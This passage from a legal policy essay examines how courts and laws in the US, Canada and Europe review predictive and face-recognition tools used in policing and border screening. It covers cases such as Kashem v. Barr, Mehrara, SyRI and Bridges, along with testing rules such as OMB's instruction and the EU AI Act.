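Sageman also relied on the base rate. He counted 120 terrorist incidents in the United States over about ten years, or roughly one for every 27.5 million people each year. If one person in 10,000 were a terrorist, a tool that flagged every terrorist and only 1 per cent of other people would still be wrong about more than 99 per cent of those it flagged.

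That calculation is sound for a tool that screens a whole population, but analysts consider only people about whom they already have intelligence, and a much larger share of those people may be dangerous. If it were one in 100, the same imaginary tool would be right about roughly half the people it flagged. Sageman could not say what the real share was, because the government had not measured it. His stronger point was that the standard itself leads to mistakes, since analysts can have reasonable suspicion about someone who is probably harmless.

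The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Cross-Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2015) asked the court to exclude testimony from Sageman, a critic of the government's predictions, under Rule 702 and *Daubert*. The predictions themselves did not have to meet those reliability rules. The government argued that Sageman's evidence did not fit the question in the case, because Congress had told officials to stop people who "may be" a threat. On this view, listing someone who never attacked anybody was an error only if the person did not meet the criteria when officials made the decision. The absence of an attack might even show that the list had worked.

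This argument has some merit. A person the authorities stop from boarding may have been dangerous, and a court cannot find out by letting them fly. But under the government's definition, nothing that happens afterwards could show that a listing was mistaken. The department argued, more practically, that the hearings and access to evidence the plaintiffs wanted would not supply the statistical testing that Sageman said was missing.

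In an *Opinion and Order* (2016), Brown rejected the attack on the predictions. She wrote that officials could not list people through guesswork or profiling, because each listing had to rest on facts already known about the person. In her view, prediction therefore added no uncertainty beyond what the reasonable-suspicion standard already allowed. This answers a charge that officials had no facts, but not Sageman's complaint that nobody had tested whether such facts indicate future violence. For example, a well-documented trip to Yemen can still be poor evidence that the traveller will attack an aircraft.

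In *Kashem v. Barr*, four US citizens appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Fisher (2019), writing for the court, ruled for the government. The plaintiffs first argued that criteria based on unreliable predictions were too vague to be constitutional. Fisher replied that the Supreme Court had already allowed predictions of future crime in decisions about pretrial juvenile detention and the death penalty. The plaintiffs objected that people in those cases had lawyers and hearings, and that courts had at least found probable cause against them. Fisher said this objection concerned due process more than vagueness.

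Under due process, courts weigh the person's interest against the government's, and consider the risk of a mistake and whether better procedures would reduce it. An error rate should help them assess that risk. The plaintiffs wanted officials to prove a threat by clear and convincing evidence. Fisher acknowledged that the government could cite no case in which reasonable suspicion had justified so serious and indefinite a restriction. He discussed the experts' opinions in two sentences of a footnote and still accepted the reasonable suspicion standard, because Congress had decided how to share out the risk of error when it used the words "may be a threat".

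The plaintiffs did gain some rights to disclosure. The government must normally give a listed person all its reasons and the original evidence. It may withhold material only if the material is classified, truly affects national security, and cannot safely be summarised for the person or shown to a lawyer with security clearance. But officials had told one plaintiff only that his 2010 trip to Yemen worried them, and the judges, after reading the secret file, decided that telling him more would be unsafe. According to the ACLU (2019), which represented the four plaintiffs, none had faced criminal charges and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

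Fisher limited the ruling to these plaintiffs and said another case might require a live hearing. The ruling would still help a government lawyer defending a secret travel-risk program, because neither court required officials to measure how often their predictions were wrong. A plaintiff could answer that *Kashem* concerned analysts' judgements about individuals, and that software applying one formula to millions of travellers is easier to test and more likely to flag harmless people. In its reply, the Justice Department had defended the listings on the ground that they were individual judgements and not statistical forecasts.

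### Canada: reviewing the reasons instead of the software

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian, was admitted to a master's course in management at a Canadian university. A visa officer refused her a study permit because the officer doubted she would go home afterwards. According to the file, the officer had used a program called Chinook.

Chinook gathers information from the immigration department's main system and displays it in a spreadsheet, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024). It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can edit. Officers see an on-screen notice, quoted by the law blog Meurrens on Immigration, that Chinook does not replace reading the documents.

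Chinook does not rank applicants itself, but it can display warnings based on what another program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, finds. That program searches past applications for patterns linked to bad outcomes, such as an officer's finding that the applicant misrepresented something, and then looks for the same patterns in new applications. Records of past outcomes have the same weakness as arrest data, because they show whom officers caught or disbelieved, not everyone who lied.

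Mehrara's lawyers argued that the software had restricted the officer's judgement, and that the government had deleted the records needed to prove it. In *Judgment and Reasons*, Justice Battista (2024) rejected both arguments but set the refusal aside. The officer had not explained why Mehrara's ties to Iran were weak even though her husband was staying there, or why a management course made no sense for someone who wanted to run a business. A different officer would have to reconsider the application.

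Battista found the software irrelevant because the mistake was visible in the written reasons. The file contained no risk warning, and the officer testified that she did not know what the warnings were. Cen and colleagues object that once the court had classed Chinook as a tool for organising information, Mehrara could not investigate whether its shortened view of her file had influenced the refusal. An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty must give the applicant a chance to respond, but one who finds the evidence insufficient can refuse at once. In another case, Mehrara's lawyer raised the concern that standard wording may make it easier to present doubts about honesty as findings of insufficient evidence.

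Still, Mehrara won without needing an expert to inspect any code. This kind of challenge works when an official must give reasons and those reasons are bad. It would fail if a risk warning had prejudiced an officer who then wrote a plausible refusal. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* adds that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gave the officer a truncated view of the application, but an applicant would need some record of that view to prove it. Every day, the department deletes the material that Chinook generates. Battista said this "may not reflect best practice", particularly in cases with risk warnings, but did not order the department to stop.

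The ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Many applicants to the United States are entitled to less, because American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's decision to deny a visa.

### Europe's limit on self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the European Union restricted the technology itself in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national police units, which compare it with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's passenger data law. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

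The Court held that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. This resembles Garrett and Rudin's argument for interpretable models, but the Court was interpreting one directive and did not ban opaque software in general.

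The scope of the restriction is debatable. A government could argue that the ruling permits a neural network that engineers train, test and then freeze, because it does not change its own criteria while in use. But the Court's reason for the restriction was that nobody may be able to say why the system flagged a particular person, and this may also be true of a frozen network.

The Court also had a measure of how often the flags were wrong, which the judges in *Kashem* lacked. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the automated result for at least five of every six people flagged. The Court did not strike the system down for this, because the directive requires a person to review each match before the authorities act on it. It stressed that the system's suitability depended on that review working properly. The five-in-six figure reflects only what reviewers concluded from the information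 they had, and it does not count dangerous passengers whom the system missed.

A passenger who goes to court must normally be able to examine the evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The judges must be able to see this evidence even when state security justifies withholding it from the passenger. If a case depended entirely on secret intelligence, a European passenger might therefore learn little more than the man who had travelled to Yemen did, but the judges would at least have to consider how the program worked.

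Checks on automated traveller screening could soon matter to many more people. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who do not need a visa to apply online before travelling to 30 European countries. It will check each application against police and migration databases, and against screening rules that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. After repeated delays, the EU scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026. A transitional period of at least six months will follow before the requirement applies in full.

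If a screening rule flags an applicant, officials in a member state must assess the case individually and may not refuse the application based on the flag alone. An applicant who is refused can appeal in the country that made the decision. *Ligue des droits humains* concerned a different law, but it would give that applicant a strong argument that the court should see the rule.

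## What could test these tools before police use them?

A Daubert hearing takes place after an arrest, and an ETIAS applicant can appeal only after a refusal. Other rules require someone to show that a tool works, or at least that someone has tested it, before an officer acts on its output. Few require an outsider to do the testing.

### A testing bill that Congress never passed

The most thorough American proposal is the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans reintroduced in February 2024. They objected in *Black Box Algorithms’ Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2024) that courts were convicting people who had no chance to see or challenge the source code used against them.

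The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would require NIST to write testing standards and test individual programs. NIST would have to use realistic data, including incomplete and contaminated samples, find the conditions in which each program stops being reliable, and publish the results online. Federal police agencies and the laboratories that work for them could use only software that NIST had tested. They would also have to publish their own validation studies. Any change that might affect a program's results would require a new test.

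The bill would also stop anyone from using a trade-secret privilege to withhold relevant evidence in a federal criminal case. The defendant would receive a working copy of the program, its source code and a record of its bugs. A judge would have to exclude the results if the developer had not submitted the current version for testing, or refused to waive legal claims against defence experts who examined it. Hunter Anderson would have received TrueAllele's source code under these terms.

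However, the bill would require software to go through NIST's tests without setting a pass mark, so police could keep using a program with a very high published error rate. The published results would still give judges independent figures, which most of them have lacked. The bill also covers only software that processes, analyses or interprets "evidence". That description fits a face search using an image from a robbery, but it might not fit a score like Chicago's, which ranks people before any particular crime. The bill's limits on police use would not bind state or city departments, which make most arrests.

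The bill, H.R. 7394, went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no further, according to Congress Docket's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a narrower bill in July 2025. It would require court orders for many face searches and have NIST develop tests, according to congress.wiki's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025). To reach local police, it would cut certain federal grants by 15 per cent where states or localities fail to comply. The site lists no progress since the bill's introduction.

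### Federal agencies that test their own tools

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) already requires federal agencies to test some AI. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used in police work to identify suspects, score individuals, forecast crime or match faces, or if it assesses the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter the country. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt.

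Before an agency uses a high-impact tool, it must test the tool in a way that reflects real use and assess its likely effects, including those on civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer affected people a human review and an appeal. OMB told agencies to stop using any tool that did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026.

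An agency must test a tool even if the vendor keeps its workings secret. If the agency cannot get the source code, model or data, it must use another method, such as querying the program and studying its outputs. It may also send test data to the vendor and collect the results. The vendor would then be running the test unsupervised, so a careful agency would at least withhold the correct answers.

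The previous version of the instruction, from 2024, was stricter about who did the testing. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* (Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues, 2024) praised it for requiring agencies to arrange an independent evaluation instead of relying only on the vendor's work. Neither version contains the presumption in favour of interpretable models that Garrett and Rudin want.

An agency can avoid the current requirements in several ways. It can decide that a tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision, much as police say that a face match is only a lead. It can call the tool a pilot, if the programme is limited in scale and duration. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB, renew it every year and normally publish a summary.

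The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used some of these exits. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that DHS and the Justice Department were among the agencies that had posted no update when the deadline passed. DHS published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier account of the safeguards. ICE had relabelled a number-plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025.

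DHS did explain one downgrade, saying that a visa database with face recognition was just an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. DHS would struggle to say the same of Mobile Fortify, ICE's street face-search app, if agents do treat a match as definitive.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on the risk that they would abscond during their immigration cases. FedScoop reports no official reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test had shown the score was useless. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the government's minimal standards of openness.

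A new DHS directive may weaken the rules further. It keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or "predictions of emotional state or future behavior". But Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the version in force since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that ban. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. OMB's conditions for waivers cover only OMB's own requirements, so they would not require DHS to announce that it had waived the ban. In September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI the contractor used against the directive.

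Someone whom agents arrest because of an untested tool cannot sue to enforce OMB's instruction, which creates no rights for the public.

### Virginia's hit rate and Washington's test access

Fifteen states had limited police use of face recognition by the end of 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*. Virginia had one of the most detailed testing rules, but that rule expired on 1 July 2026.

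Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, a state purchasing office could approve only programs that NIST had evaluated. Each program needed a true positive rate of at least 98 per cent on relevant photographs and minimal differences in performance between demographic groups. The state police had to publish a report every year and keep records good enough for defence lawyers to use. An operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a crime, and lost their job after a second offence.

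The law required a 98 per cent hit rate but set no maximum for false positives, so the requirement was weaker than it sounds. Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) shows that a program could qualify on tests that compared one photograph with another, without any minimum score on database searches. It could also qualify on searches with no threshold, in which NIST counted how often the right person came first. Neither result measures how often a search will lead police to an innocent person when the offender is not in the database.

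Virginia also barred police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. The rule forced detectives to find other evidence, but it could leave a judge unaware of where a suspect's name had come from, as happened in the Cleveland case.

When the law expired, an older, stricter law returned for campus police. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now forbids them to buy or use face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Virginia Law Bans Local Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) describes the same ban for local police. That ban has probably returned too, because Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the whole 2022 act as expiring. The older ban did not cover the state police, who may therefore have no specific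 rule now that the detailed testing rule has expired.

The Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020) requires agencies to test face recognition in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020) requires agencies to make vendors provide technical access for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce it.

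The vendor can keep its proprietary data secret, so the law treats access to a working system as an adequate substitute for disclosure. But these provisions do not specify who will carry out or pay for the independent tests, and they do not require police to stop using the software during the 90 days. A department might also argue that a lead needs no operational test because it has no legal effect.

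### What a buyer can demand

Police have the most influence over a vendor before they sign a contract. Federal agencies must now secure the right to regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system's performance and risks, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. OMB also encourages agencies to check that the vendor has not trained its system on the test data.

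The Policing Project, which publishes a checklist for state legislators, distinguishes three types of test: technology tests of the algorithm, scenario tests that simulate a real use, and operational tests of the system as police run it. It recommends buying only from vendors with good NIST results across demographic groups, then running operational tests at least once a year.

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives an example of what scenario tests can reveal. In a 2025 study for DHS, some systems that relied on older, non-proprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7 per cent of lighter-skinned people but only about 76 per cent of darker-skinned people in certain scenarios. This failure occurred before matching began, so a test that started with cropped portraits could have missed it.

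A useful contract would therefore let the department test the program on its own old surveillance stills and publish the results. It would also require the vendor to announce updates and keep old versions, so that a defence expert could repeat a search. Chicago's police ended their heat list without ever having received its algorithm, which they might have obtained if they had secured the right to it at the start. But a contract normally binds only the parties who signed it, so if a department likes a tool and never uses its right to test it, a suspect can't use that right.

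### SyRI and *Bridges*

Two European judgments from 2020 show what can happen when an authority lacks such access. In both cases the authority was already using the system, but people could challenge it without first facing arrest or trial.

SyRI was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. It combined data such as work, housing, debt and benefit records, and a secret risk model flagged people for investigation. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state, which refused to reveal the model because fraudsters might adapt to it.

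In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had given them too little information to check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law did not require enough independent review beforehand. They held that the law had no binding effect, which ended the use of SyRI. The state did not appeal.

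The state lost because nobody could verify SyRI. The judges had no error rate to consider and did not find that the system made many mistakes. The burden of proof is similar in a Daubert hearing, but there a defendant can at most get one piece of evidence excluded.

The British case concerned cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for using the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that this use was unlawful. Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force's assessment of the effect on privacy was inadequate.

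The force had also breached its legal duty to consider equality, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges called this understandable but said the police still had to meet the duty and could not delegate it. The force had analysed its false alerts, but the system deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody could compare the false alerts with the make-up of the crowd. Having an officer review each alert was not enough either, since people also make mistakes.

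The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it did not find that the software was biased. It left the police free to try again with better rules and proper checks. The British police had to satisfy themselves that the tool was fair even though the vendor kept details of it secret, whereas American defendants have had to explain why they need a vendor's secrets.

### The EU AI Act

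Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned selling or using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling (automated analysis of personal data) or on personality traits. Regulators can fine companies that break the ban up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether regulators can also fine public bodies such as police forces.

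A face-reading terrorist classifier is close to a typical example of what this ban covers, and good test results would not exempt it. A Chicago-style score is a harder case because of the word "solely". A department could argue that staff had added their own intelligence to the rankings, as Chicago's did. The Act also allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linking someone to criminal activity. It separately bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its own.

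The Act classes many other policing tools as high-risk, including face searches, lie detectors and crime-risk scores that do not rely solely on profiling. Their developers will have to test them, document their accuracy and design them to keep logs. Police will have to assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and send the result to a regulator.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Policing and border tools are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties for them now start on 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities are already using by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first.

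Under the EU's AI Act, developers of crime-risk scores will assess their own products. Face recognition developers can do the same if they fully follow official European standards. If they don't, the regulator must assess any system meant for police. A regulator can demand source code only when it needs the code to judge compliance and testing and documents have proved insufficient. The Act keeps the entries for police systems in a confidential section of the EU's register.

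Police will also need approval from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours for many searches of recorded images, but not to make an initial identification of a suspect from verifiable facts about an offence. This exception appears to cover the most common use of face search, identifying the person in a surveillance still.

### Compared with a Daubert hearing

| Rule | When it applies | Who tests | Are results public? | If the tool fails |
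|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daubert hearing | After charges, if a party offers the result | Each side's experts, often relying on the vendor's studies | Usually, through court records | The jury does not hear the result |
| Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act (never passed) | Before federal use | NIST | Yes | No pass mark, but untested software is barred |
| OMB's instruction | Before federal use | The agency, or the vendor using the agency's data | Inventory entries only | The agency must stop, unless it has a waiver |
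| Virginia's rule (expired) | Before approval for purchase | NIST | Yes | The state refuses approval |
| Washington's rule | Before deployment, with access for later tests | The agency and independent testers | Not required | The vendor has 90 days to reduce unfair differences |
| SyRI judgment | Once the law is in force | Nobody, which was the problem | No | The court ends the system |
| *Bridges* duty | Before and during use | The police, or a tester they hire | Not required | A court declares the use unlawful |
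| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | Before sale or use, from December 2027 | Mostly the developer | Not for police tools | A regulator can order withdrawal or impose fines |

A Daubert hearing comes last, but unlike most of these rules, it involves a defence lawyer who has every reason to look for faults. Nobody has the job of finding faults when an agency tests a tool it already wants to use.

The effect of a Daubert ruling is much narrower. Police can normally go on using a tool after one court has excluded its results, because judges seldom order changes to the tool itself. Roth describes an exception in New Jersey. An expert reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine, and recorded 19,500 errors, nine of which the expert thought could affect a reading. The court still allowed the readings as evidence, but it ordered changes to the program for future use.

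Better disclosure would help more defendants ask for a hearing, though only after police have acted. In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition in their investigation (Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*).

### Cost, evasion and lost tools

Small police departments may not be able to afford testing. Virginia offers some evidence on this. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) reports that 151 of 154 departments said they had not used face recognition in 2023 or 2024, while the state's rules were in force. Of the 132 that had never considered it, 67 cited a lack of money and 37 a lack of staff, but only eight cited difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules.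 Departments that cited money or staff may partly have meant what they would need to comply with the rules. Even so, the rules do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* reports that Bristol's police started a programme under them in June 2025.

The survey also showed the limits of self-reporting, since three departments had used face recognition without reporting it. Two said that publishing the data could harm ongoing investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. The state police did file reports, and Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) recorded no searches.

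Departments could reduce the cost by sharing tests. Lieu's bill would give NIST $5 million a year, or 4 per cent of the value of ICE's monitoring contract, for its work on face recognition. A local test could also be small. If a department ran 300 old stills of people known not to be in its database, and its examiners never named a wrong person, it could be 95 per cent confident that their error rate in such cases was below about 1 per cent.

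The Dutch government's worry about evasion is a reason to keep the warning signs a system looks for from the public, but not from an independent tester who has promised confidentiality. Publishing an error rate reveals much less. A robber gains little from learning that a face search returns the wrong person one time in fifty, although a detailed list of the camera angles that defeat it would be more useful.

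Police also fear losing tools that solve crimes. Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) describes the state legislature's debate that year over replacing its ban. The bill's sponsor pointed out that the state police were already using face recognition and asked members, "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?" Rules can also allow for emergencies. The EU AI Act will let police use an unassessed system during an imminent threat to life, provided they seek authorisation without delay and discard the results if the regulator refuses. This exception is safer than an open-ended "pilot" because someone outside the force has to approve it.

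Testing can also help police keep a tool. After *Bridges*, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, and published its results in 2023. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups when the software ran at or above its default threshold. At lower thresholds, the software produced more false matches for Black people. The laboratory did not need the vendor's training data to learn this. Both forces kept using live face recognition.
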